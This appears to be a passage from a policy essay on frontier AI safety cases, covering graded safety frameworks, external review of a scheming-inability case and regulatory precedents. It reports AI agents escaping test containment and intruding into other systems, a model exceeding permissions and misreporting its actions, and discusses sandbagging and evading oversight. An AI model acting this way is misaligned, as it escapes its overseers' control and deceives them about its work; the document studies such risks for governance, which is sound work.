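Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety frameworks that twelve developers published to meet commitments made around a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six other companies had made the same commitment but had not published a framework. The graders, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion. A framework that addressed a criterion with decent information but important gaps earned 50%. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

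| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of the twelve | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 54% |
| **Identifying risks** | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| **Analysing risks** | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| **Reducing risks** | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| **Governance** | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% | 75% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best provision in any of the twelve frameworks. This score exceeds the median by the widest margin in governance, which covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits them. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is partly because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas people are still developing methods for analysing AI risk. If so, immature science doesn't excuse the low governance scores, and a legal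 duty could improve them now.

The company that scored highest on one part of governance often scored low on another. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities, and 0% for internal audit. Anthropic scored 75% for having a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who approves training and deployment decisions, but 10% for advisory committees. All twelve companies scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, though Anthropic has since partly made this promise in its agreement with METR.

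These scores measure what companies have promised in writing. As the graders acknowledge, a careful company with a thin framework would score badly, and a company that broke detailed promises would score well. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. Rankings also depend on the method. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers safety practices more broadly, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

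A company could raise its SaferAI score merely by writing firmer sentences, and a regulator who relied on such scores would risk the mistake Edelman saw judges make. Stelling and colleagues think current frameworks may be more useful to companies refining their own risk management than to outsiders trying to hold them to account. That would fit the learning account, but the graders couldn't check this from outside the companies.

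### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's staff wrote the 2025 sabotage report as practice, and the company then published risk reports in February and August 2026. As the learning account predicts, the trial run became routine, even though no law required this kind of argument.

Part of the process is public. METR and two of the writers' colleagues reviewed the pilot. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the decision and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them, and they found no standing body responsible for challenging them. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, so the current arrangement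 may differ.

It is unclear how many people at Anthropic write or review risk reports, or whether a report has ever delayed a release. METR's criticism affected the wording of one report, which is a weak sign of learning. The August report may be a stronger sign, because it disclosed the gap in Anthropic's filtering of contractors' conversations. If staff discovered the gap while writing the report, the exercise worked as supporters of safety cases hope. If they already knew about it, the exercise only led them to admit it, though a company that cared only about appearances would have had little reason to do so publicly.

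Google DeepMind has published the scheming case by Phuong and colleagues, but its policy is vague about who reviews such work. Under that policy, as quoted in *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The examples given are two Google DeepMind safety councils and a Google compliance council. From this wording, an outsider can't tell which body decides or whether its members are independent of the teams building the model.

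In the framework that SaferAI graded, Google DeepMind also described its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and attached no level of acceptable risk to them. It isn't clear that any company rule would hold back a later model that scored above the cut-offs in the scheming case. Every model tested scored below those cut-offs, so the case gave no grounds for holding one back. It also isn't clear how many people at the company work on safety cases or whether a safety case has ever delayed a release.

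### OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident

At the start of summer 2026, OpenAI's written procedures provided for more review than Google DeepMind's. Under the framework that SaferAI graded, staff wrote one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed both and made recommendations, though the company's leaders could decide without it. A committee of the board could reverse the leaders' decision. The committee had lost much of its original expertise by 2025, when Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that only two of the five senior staff first named to it were still in similar roles.

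In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some safeguards reduced. According to the company's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible, so a safety case due at public release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

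CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. The company concluded that its alignment work had failed as much as its security had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that staff had missed or failed to act on several signs that models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments.

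On 28 May, during those same weeks, OpenAI published its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework. This looks like Edelman's account, in which the paperwork is in order while the practice fails, though a company-wide policy document isn't designed to catch one model misbehaving. A safety case for the hacking tests might have done better, because its writer would have had to support the claim that the test environment could contain the models.

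The law did little to help people learn from the incident. California officials said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and they published 91 pages of analysis. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded most of the period when staff missed the warnings, which is what an outsider would most need to study to learn why OpenAI's safety organisation failed.

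### What OpenAI proposes to require before training continues

That summer, OpenAI paused its employees' access to a model trained for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not covered, as it described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026. Staff used the failures to write new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions, and then restored limited access. This is a good example of a company acting on a finding, though it didn't involve a safety case.

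The two-week pause in some training followed in August. In September, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Days later, on 28 September, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, so it can teach a model to cheat if cheating earns the reward. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and offered its guidelines as a first step.

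*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes the technical safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* outlines the rest.

| Subject | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| **Alignment** | Check training data with AI agents and by hand. Penalise models that exploit flaws in a task. Track whether the model recognises tests, and set thresholds that block the run. Hide the model's written reasoning from automated graders, so that it doesn't learn to disguise it. |
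| **Containment** | Use partly trained versions of frontier models to attack the test environment and every service the model could reach. |
| **Monitoring** | Watch agents live, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically before harm occurs. Keep records that nobody can alter. |
| **Decisions** | Write down dissents that imagine how the run could go wrong. Get approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Carry out audits, list the remaining risks, and keep the ability to pause or roll back the run. |
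| **Incidents** | Tell staff, find the root cause, and disclose the findings publicly afterwards. |

The proposal addresses two criticisms of AI safety cases. The work would begin during training, which meets one complaint by Feakins and colleagues. The written dissents could also counter confirmation bias, because someone would be assigned to argue that the run is dangerous.

But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. They also read more like a list of good practices than an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Mowshowitz worries about this reliance on lists, and doubts that following every item would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. He still thinks full adoption would put the company "miles ahead"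 of current practice.

OpenAI had resumed frontier training by 23 October, when it described its new defences in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it said it had introduced safety cases, trained frontier models without live internet access, and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. It also said these requirements slowed its releases. If this is right, safety cases have begun to affect a developer's decisions, but outsiders can't check that without seeing the cases.

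OpenAI began writing safety cases for training only after its agents had broken into another company. That accident did more than any legal duty to prompt the change, as the Piper Alpha disaster did for offshore safety cases. People who want to wait could take this as evidence that companies learn without a mandate. Supporters of an early duty could reply that a duty would have made OpenAI start earlier.

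### Who can say no

The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the company cancelled it because the model exceeded its permissions and was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. But according to Mowshowitz, Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A model that misleads its users is a bad product as well as a risk, so safety staff may not have had to overrule anybody. OpenAI also had a model less than a month old to sell instead. A harder test would be whether OpenAI held back a model that customers wanted but safety staff thought too dangerous.

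It isn't clear who at OpenAI would win that argument. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July, and his teams moved under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, according to Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left*. She reports to the chief research officer, according to the aidatumpoint newsletter's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. The head of safety, whose approval a training run would need under the September guidelines, therefore seems to sit in the research chain of command. OpenAI disputes a Financial Times report, covered in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, that it also disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks.

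A reasonable argument for placing safety staff inside the research organisation is that they can influence how a model is trained, as Feakins and colleagues would want, while reviewers in a separate department may hear about problems late. But then somebody outside research has to be able to refuse approval. At OpenAI that leaves the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee, and OpenAI says only that they "may" review and oversee its judgements.

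Experienced people have also left. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, resigned around the start of October after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that rushing from one launch to the next left OpenAI too little room for care, and he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. His account resembles Edelman's, because he produced the documents and did not think the company was careful enough.

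Robinson's view gives opponents of safety cases little support, however. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports that he wants AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. Safety cases are one way to do that. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that they were accused of, among other things, passing some of it to an outside review group without following the proper procedure. The researchers say they acted within their responsibilities. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI said its investigation had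 found a wider breach of trust and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't judge who is right without the evidence, but either way, employees may now hesitate to tell an outside reviewer that an argument is weak.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four such outside reviewers, METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, and said their work would complement its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of these four but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

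Six people from Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will spend four months testing four claims: training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, strong tests do not provoke subversion, models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. A safety case about scheming would need much the same claims.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. If Apollo reports that one of the four claims failed, readers can see whether OpenAI pauses a run, fixes the problem or carries on training.

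## Whether government reviewers can learn by reviewing weak cases

Apollo's staff will spend four months inside OpenAI testing claims, but a government official who receives a safety case will usually have to judge it from the document alone, by a deadline. Supporters of an early requirement expect officials to improve by reading safety cases, including weak ones. The closest test of this so far is an outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case. The reviewers were not officials, but they worked much as officials might, from a published paper and with little help from the company.

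Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four months of one person's full-time work. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, machine learning, AI testing and governance, and some had never worked on a safety case. Google DeepMind clarified the safety case's top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

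### What six outsiders found

The team began by reading about safety cases and a method called Assurance 2.0, which has reviewers look for reasons to doubt a case until no credible doubt could change its conclusion. Each member then read Google DeepMind's case alone and listed doubts. They split up the work over the next six weeks. Two people each checked the logic of half the argument, then criticised the other's findings. The team also drew a model of the system, worked out four ways an AI model used inside the company could cause severe harm, weighed the test results and searched for counterexamples. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion.

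Some of the problems arose because the case was unclear about what it claimed, what it covered and what it was for. Google DeepMind claimed that its model could not cause severe harm but did not define severe harm, so the reviewers adopted their own definition: a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by Google DeepMind or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. They also couldn't tell whether anyone had used the case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model card cites it, but the company's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Reviewers can't judge whether the evidence in a case is strong enough unless they know which decision it supports.

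The reviewers' most serious objection was to the premise that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm. They cited two accidents against it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases the ordinary checks let a bad change through without anyone having to hide it.

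These examples weaken the premise but don't refute it. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and both examples were accidents, while most of Google DeepMind's argument concerns a model that does harm on purpose. But the reviewers understood that the company meant its top claim to cover any severe harm, whether or not the model was scheming, so accidents do count against it. A scheming model could also presumably disguise a damaging change as the kind of mistake that checks already miss. Société Générale, which the reviewers mention only in passing, is a better example. The French bank lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader deliberately hid his bets from its controls, though Google DeepMind could reply that he was unusually good at evading oversight.

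The tests also covered less than one would expect from their number. Nine of the eleven self-awareness tests checked whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. Google DeepMind's cut-off was also nine, so a model could reach it with that one ability, while a model that understood its situation in every other way might pass only two. The reviewers thought only two of the five tests of evading oversight gave meaningful support to the company's claim. The cut-off there was four, so a model could pass both and still fall below it.

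One counter-case argued that a developer can't establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability just by watching it do tasks, since the model might perform badly on purpose. It added that engineers of other systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show that the chance of failure is around one in a billion. Even if every test perfectly copied real use, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion tests in a row without a failure.

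Another counter-case was that the company had never described its oversight in practical terms, such as who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in, and who can switch the model off. Reviewers also tire of alerts and come to trust AI. In one of Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time. The last counter-case was that test scores reveal little about the company, such as whether it controls changes to a model after testing or whether anyone can overrule commercial pressure.

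The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although Google DeepMind may have intended it only as research. Some of their complaints, such as those about departures from a preferred notation, would matter little to an official, but their objections to the premise and the tests would matter in any format. They praised the company for arguing clearly and publishing its tests, and said the gaps reflected the state of the field.

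### What the team learned about reviewing

Many of the problems were clear once the team had pooled its lists from the first reading. Members with more experience of AI, testing and safety assurance spotted more of them. This supports the idea that experience makes better reviewers, but the team had only six members and published no figures. Their experience also came from related fields, since hardly any AI safety cases existed to practise on. Because the team reviewed only one case, it could not show whether people improve from one case to the next.

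Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to work out the routes to harm themselves before reading the developer's list, and to work alone before they meet, so that neither the company nor a confident colleague sets the agenda. Like Leveson, they think reviewers should set out to show that the system is unsafe. They also suggest that reviewers form their own view before asking the developer which parts of its case are weakest. When Barrett and colleagues checked their final findings against their first lists, they saw that they had left several early doubts undeveloped. One was that the case treats scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when a model might be partly able to do it.

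Two people tried confirmation theory, which rates a result by how much more likely it would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They said it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but that the ratings were not directly useful. They didn't publish numbers because any they chose would have been highly subjective.

The method works better when a reviewer can calculate the probabilities. Suppose the true success rate with web search is 10%, as in the Larch trial. If Larch added nothing, the trial's 4 successes in 30 would occur about 18% of the time. If it added 10 percentage points, which is the company's limit, they would occur about 13% of the time. The result is only about 1.3 times as likely if Larch added nothing, so it barely helps a reviewer distinguish the two possibilities. Nobody can do the same calculation for a claim that a model isn't able to scheme.

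The review also gives an idea of what a trainee would need, and how much of it she could pick up from weak cases.

| What a reviewer needs | Example from the review | Can weak cases teach it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge of the system** | The team drew a model with 11 components, including memory, tools and monitors, and noted that the company's tests covered only one. | A little, but she also has to see how the developer uses the model. |
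| **Argument analysis** | They noticed that a model with no awareness of its situation could still do harm if someone put the relevant facts in its prompt. | Yes. Weak cases offer plenty of practice. |
| **Hazard analysis** | They found routes to harm that require neither of the two abilities, such as an engineer giving a coding agent too much access. | Only if she lists the hazards before reading the developer's account. |
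| **Statistics of testing** | They saw that nine tests measured one ability. | Yes, if the developer supplies the test designs and results. |
| **Access** | They had no hazard records and no description of the company's oversight. | No. The developer has to grant it, or a law has to require it. |

### How many reviewers an office would need

If five developers each filed four safety cases a year, the 20 reviews would take 80 person-months at four person-months each, or nearly seven people working full-time without holidays. That covers one round of comments, and a second round of the same length would raise the number to about 13 people. The Google DeepMind case dealt with only one kind of risk. If every release came with separate cases on biology, cyberattacks and scheming, the office would have 60 reviews a year and need 20 people for a single round.

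Finding the time is harder. Four people working full-time could in principle finish a review in the four weeks allowed in the earlier example of a provisional law. But they would need the right mix of skills, and cases would arrive in bunches. With 20 cases a year, an office would have one or two open on average. If three companies released models in the same month, it would need 12 reviewers.

Without that kind of staffing, reviews will lag behind releases. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. METR had better access than Barrett's team, yet its reviews of Anthropic's August risk report took more than two months to appear. Delaying releases until reviews are finished would also be expensive. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that developers recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up.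 A three-month review could take up most of that period.

The safety case may also expire before the review is finished. Google DeepMind expected its case to hold for immediate successors of the tested models for about four months, so a three-month review would have left about a month. The review actually came out in April 2026, almost a year after the case. That was far too late to affect a release, but the delay hardly reduced the review's value as practice. An office could therefore send short comments before release and use expired cases for longer training reviews. By the time of those reviews, it might also know whether the developer's forecasts had come true.

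A government office might work faster than the six reviewers did if it could send a case back. The reviewers said that if they had been in closer contact with the company, they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early and asked for the missing material. Instead, they spent some of their time producing a system model and a list of hazards that they thought the developer should have supplied. But returning a case saves work only if the next version is better, and a developer with a launch date may add pages without improving the case.

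### Who works in government offices now

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Mint's *AI oversight* calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI models and says the government gave it £240 million in 2025. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

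*Misuse Red Team*, an AI Security Institute job advert that closed in September 2026, offered salaries mostly between £65,000 and £145,000. A fairly senior reviewer on £110,000 would cost about £128,000 with pension contributions. Twenty of them would cost about £2.6 million, or 4% of the institute's annual budget. Even at British salaries, the same 20 people would cost about a third of the $10 million that CAISI, the American testing centre, receives.

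AISI could therefore afford the reviewers, but it has mostly hired for a different job. The advert is for people who have done research on large language models, have published at leading conferences and can write clean research code. Those skills suit a team that attacks safeguards, but the advert does not mention safety engineering or hazard analysis, which Barrett's team relied on. AISI does have people who have drafted safety cases, but the latest of the three posts on its blog filed under that subject is from February 2025. Most of its work since then has been on testing and research into safeguards.

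Another job advertised by the AI Security Institute, in risk modelling, is closer to what a reviewer would need. In the advert, the institute promises to draw on expertise that exists only in government, especially in national security. An intelligence agency is better placed than Larch's developer to estimate how many people try to make biological weapons, so officials might be able to fill some gaps that companies can't.

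Money will not solve every hiring problem. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff, and that lengthy security checks can stop experts who haven't lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. That would be a problem for a reviewer who has to combine secret estimates with technical knowledge.

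AISI's other weakness is that developers don't have to send it safety cases. If it publicly graded companies' arguments, some might stop cooperating on tests. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as already in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

The EU's AI Office can obtain Model Reports from companies that sign the code of practice, but only some of its planned staff would be able to judge a safety argument. When the European Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 people, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists.

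Despite its upheavals, CAISI still had some testers working in July, when it and AISI published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on AISI's blog. But CAISI has less money than AISI and lacks the AI Office's power to request documents.

### Learning without finding out who was right

People get better at judging when they find out which of their past judgements were wrong, and reviewers of cases like Larch's will rarely find out.

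If every safety case an office receives is inadequate, a trainee can be right every time by rejecting them all, and she gets no practice at telling a sound argument from an unsound one, or a fatal flaw from a minor one. Probably no current case for a highly capable model would meet the standards that Barrett's team borrowed from aviation and carmaking. Trainees would need some good examples, which for now would have to come from other industries.

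The team's suggestion for training newcomers would partly address this. An expert would take them through safety cases from elsewhere, then have them review a small one that another team had already reviewed, so that they could compare findings. The earlier team may have missed things too, but the newcomers would at least see any problems it had found that they had overlooked.

An office could also plant flaws in an old case. It could make a forecast more optimistic, delete a route to harm, or replace varied tests with near copies. Airports train baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures. The office would then know how many planted flaws each reviewer found and how often she objected to something sound.

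Measuring reviewers' progress would take many planted flaws. If a reviewer found 12 out of 20, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. To reliably detect an improvement from 60% to 75%, an office would need roughly 150 flaws before the training and another 150 after it. For an office of seven, that is about 21 per person each time, which is manageable on practice cases.

The greater limitation is that people can plant only flaws they have thought of. If nobody in the office has considered trained microbiologists, nobody will remove them from a case to test whether reviewers notice. Finding planted flaws also trains people to read arguments, but a well-written argument can still be wrong about the model.

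In an auditing game, one team prepares models, some of which hide their abilities, and another team tries to identify which ones do. AISI reported in December 2025 on a game that tested ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform. An office could write an ordinary inability argument for a model that hides its abilities and see whether the office's reviewers accepted it. Because the first team knows which models hide abilities, a reviewer who accepted the argument would learn within days that she had been fooled, and no harm would be done. However, people trained these models to hide abilities, and a model that learned to do so by itself might behave differently.

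Rival teams are easier to arrange. While one team reviewed Larch's case in the usual way, another could write the strongest argument against it, as Barrett's team did with its counter-cases. Each would find out what it had missed. This could nearly double the work if both teams started from scratch, and two teams with the same training may miss the same problems. It also wouldn't settle which team was right. Barrett's team said its counter-cases showed only that Google DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, not that severe harm would occur.

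Incidents can settle such arguments. In April 2026 the reviewers described a scenario in which a researcher tests an AI agent with too many permissions and an open internet connection, and the agent steals credentials and sets itself up outside the company. The attack on Hugging Face that July differed in its details, but it would have shown an official who had dismissed this kind of escape in April that she was wrong.

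Small experiments can serve the same purpose sooner. Barrett's team had argued that Google DeepMind's tests would miss awareness that a model might pick up about its situation from its surroundings. In the same month, AISI reported that it had put an open-source AI agent in a sealed test environment and tried to hide where the agent was. The agent named the institute, inferred who was running it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

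People learn from incidents mostly when they overlooked a danger that then appeared. A reviewer who accepted a biology safety case that was wrong but had no consequences learns little from incidents, and she hears of those at other companies only if somebody reports them.

### Testing whether a decision-maker understands the case

Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield, who both worked on the review, also co-wrote the August 2026 paper that proposed requiring decision-makers to show they understand a safety case. Under this proposal, the decision-maker would prepare a short safety case about herself, with the top claim that she understands enough to make the decision. She would have to cover the argument for safety, the system and its surroundings, the decision she will be accountable for, and her reasons for framing the decision as she did.

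For each of these, the official would need evidence that she can explain it, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise her view. She would also list what she does not understand and say whether it matters. An official deciding on Larch might have to explain where the 10-point threshold came from, predict what would happen if volunteers had more time, and name a result that would change her mind. If she felt uneasy about the case without knowing why, she should treat that as a sign that it may have a defeater she hasn't found.

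The researchers tried the method on an invented robotics company that wants a frontier AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The company's decision-maker could draw on Google DeepMind's scheming case and the review of it. Working through the method led the researchers to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They also applied it to the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, to test it under much greater uncertainty. They concluded that people could use the method in both settings, but this is their own assessment, and the method has not yet been tried on real decision-makers.

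Such a test would catch the most basic failures. QinetiQ's representative, who signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports, probably could not have explained it. The test would help less with an official who fully understands a bad argument, unless the questions pushed her to challenge it. The researchers also expect that the most serious decisions would require more understanding than one person could hold, so a group would have to share it. That would make it harder to say whose understanding to test.

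Of the five abilities, prediction would do the most for learning, because the office could check both its officials' and the developer's forecasts about Larch against later tests. It could then see which of its staff were improving and which were only becoming more confident. For claims that a model is not hiding its aims, the office could score only predictions about models deliberately trained to hide their aims.

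## Whether weak first requirements tighten or become the accepted standard

Officials who learn to judge safety cases will need a law that lets them act on what they have learned. Supporters of a weak first requirement are counting on legislators to strengthen it later, while critics expect it to stay as it is. In other fields, some weak first rules were later strengthened and others stayed weak.

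### How a first rule sticks, and how it tightens

Suppose Larch's developer has spent three years filing safety cases under a law that lets officials comment but not refuse. Several things would stand in the way of a stricter law. The company would treat its old cases as precedents, since the office let them pass. It would have built its tests, templates and staff around the existing rule, and would have to pay again to change them. Its trade association would defend the rule in the legislature, while the people a stricter rule might save don't know who they are. And legislators who believed they had dealt with AI safety would have moved on to other issues.

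Other things would push towards a stricter law. The filings might contain evidence of the rule's faults, such as a run of forecasts that turned out wrong. The office would employ people whose job was to notice such faults and who knew enough to draft a better rule. Some companies would gain from a stricter rule, including auditors and any developer that already ran large trials and resented rivals that didn't. An accident could also make the old rule impossible to defend.

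All of these pressures can act on the same rule at once, so listing them doesn't settle which will be strongest. Europe's carbon market and US limits on car exhaust, for example, tightened over time, while the easier US route for approving medical devices and the country's 1976 chemicals law stayed weak for decades.

### Two rules that tightened

Since 2005 the EU has made power stations, refineries, steelworks and similar plants hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Governments cap the number of permits, and companies can trade them. The European Commission describes the first period, from 2005 to 2007, as a pilot of "learning by doing". Governments had no reliable figures for what each plant emitted, so they set the caps by estimate. They gave almost all the permits away.

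The estimates were too high. *Over-Allocation or Abatement* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006) reported that the first verified figures, released on 15 May 2006, showed emissions about 4% below the number of permits. Some of that gap may have been real cuts in pollution. The price of a permit had dropped sharply that spring, and in 2007 it reached zero. Lobbying was partly to blame for the surplus. In *Emissions trading scheme flawed allocation process exposed* (2007), a page from the wind industry group EWEA, the economist Michael Grubb said companies had lobbied on grounds of competitiveness and governments had been free to hand permits to their own firms. He compared this to letting every country print its own euros.

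The first lesson that Ifri, a French think tank, drew from the EU's pilot carbon market was "Do not demand perfection from a prototype." Permit prices fell to zero during the pilot, but it made thousands of plants measure their emissions. Officials used those figures to set the next cap about 6.5% below the 2005 level. The penalty for each tonne without a permit rose from €40 to €100. Companies couldn't carry spare permits over from the pilot, so the surplus disappeared.

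Experience also led the EU to change who paid for permits. In *Auctioning under Cap and Trade* (Delbeke, 2009), a Commission official told American senators that power companies had raised their prices to cover the value of permits they had received for free. From 2013 the EU made most of these companies buy their permits, and it replaced the national caps with a single cap that shrank by 1.74% a year.

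The second period also had a surplus of permits, because the 2008 recession cut emissions more than anyone had planned for. Companies could keep their spare permits this time, so the surplus depressed the price for years. The market still cut emissions, according to *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*. Permits sold for an average of €64.74 at auction in 2024, according to ICAP. *Dual CO2 mitigations with diminishing margins* reports that covered emissions were 47.6% lower in 2023 than in 2005. Subsidies for wind and solar power explain part of that fall.

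Controls on car exhaust took longer. California set limits for 1966 models, and the federal government followed for 1968 models. Manufacturers had said they needed until 1967, but California's law made controls compulsory once officials had approved two workable devices. In June 1964 they approved four, all made by independent companies. That summer the car companies announced that they could fit their own devices to the 1966 models.

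In 1970 Congress ordered 90% cuts in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions for 1975 car models and in nitrogen oxides for 1976 models, though manufacturers had no proven way to achieve them. The EPA and Congress postponed the deadlines several times, but most new cars had catalytic converters from 1975. The limit on nitrogen oxides fell from about 3 grams a mile in 1973 to 1 gram in 1981. It reached 0.4 grams, roughly the level Congress had wanted for 1976, only in the mid-1990s, and fell to 0.07 grams by 2009.

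When Congress stopped states from setting their own exhaust limits in 1967, it exempted California, which had set limits first. From 1977 it let other states copy California's limits. Manufacturers therefore had to build cleaner cars for a large part of the market before the whole country required them.

Stricter emissions limits didn't always make cars cleaner. In 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect official tests and clean up their exhaust only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the limit. Stricter limits can also be reversed, as in June 2025, when Congress and President Trump revoked several of the exemptions that let California set tighter limits than the federal ones.

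### Two rules that stuck

In May 1976 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to review medical devices before sale. Reviewing every device already in use would have been impossible, so the law included a shortcut, known as 510(k) after its section number. A company could sell a new device after showing that it was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. Congress expected the FDA to move the riskier types to full approval over time.

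The FDA was slow to do so. In 1990 Congress told it to sort out the remaining high-risk types, but in 2009 congressional auditors found that companies could still use the shortcut for 20 of them. Full approval took FDA staff about 1,200 hours, compared with 20 for the shortcut, according to figures the Supreme Court cited in 1996. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an expert body the FDA had asked for advice, concluded that resemblance to an old device couldn't establish safety and recommended replacing the system, but the FDA kept it.

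The fault compounds because each cleared device can serve as the comparison for the next. DePuy began selling a metal-on-metal hip implant in the United States in 2005 and recalled it in 2010, after surgeons had put it into about 93,000 patients worldwide. In 2013 Brent Ardaugh and two colleagues traced the chain of comparisons behind it through 95 earlier devices over more than 50 years. The FDA later required full approval for hips of that kind, but still allowed most other devices to be cleared by comparison.

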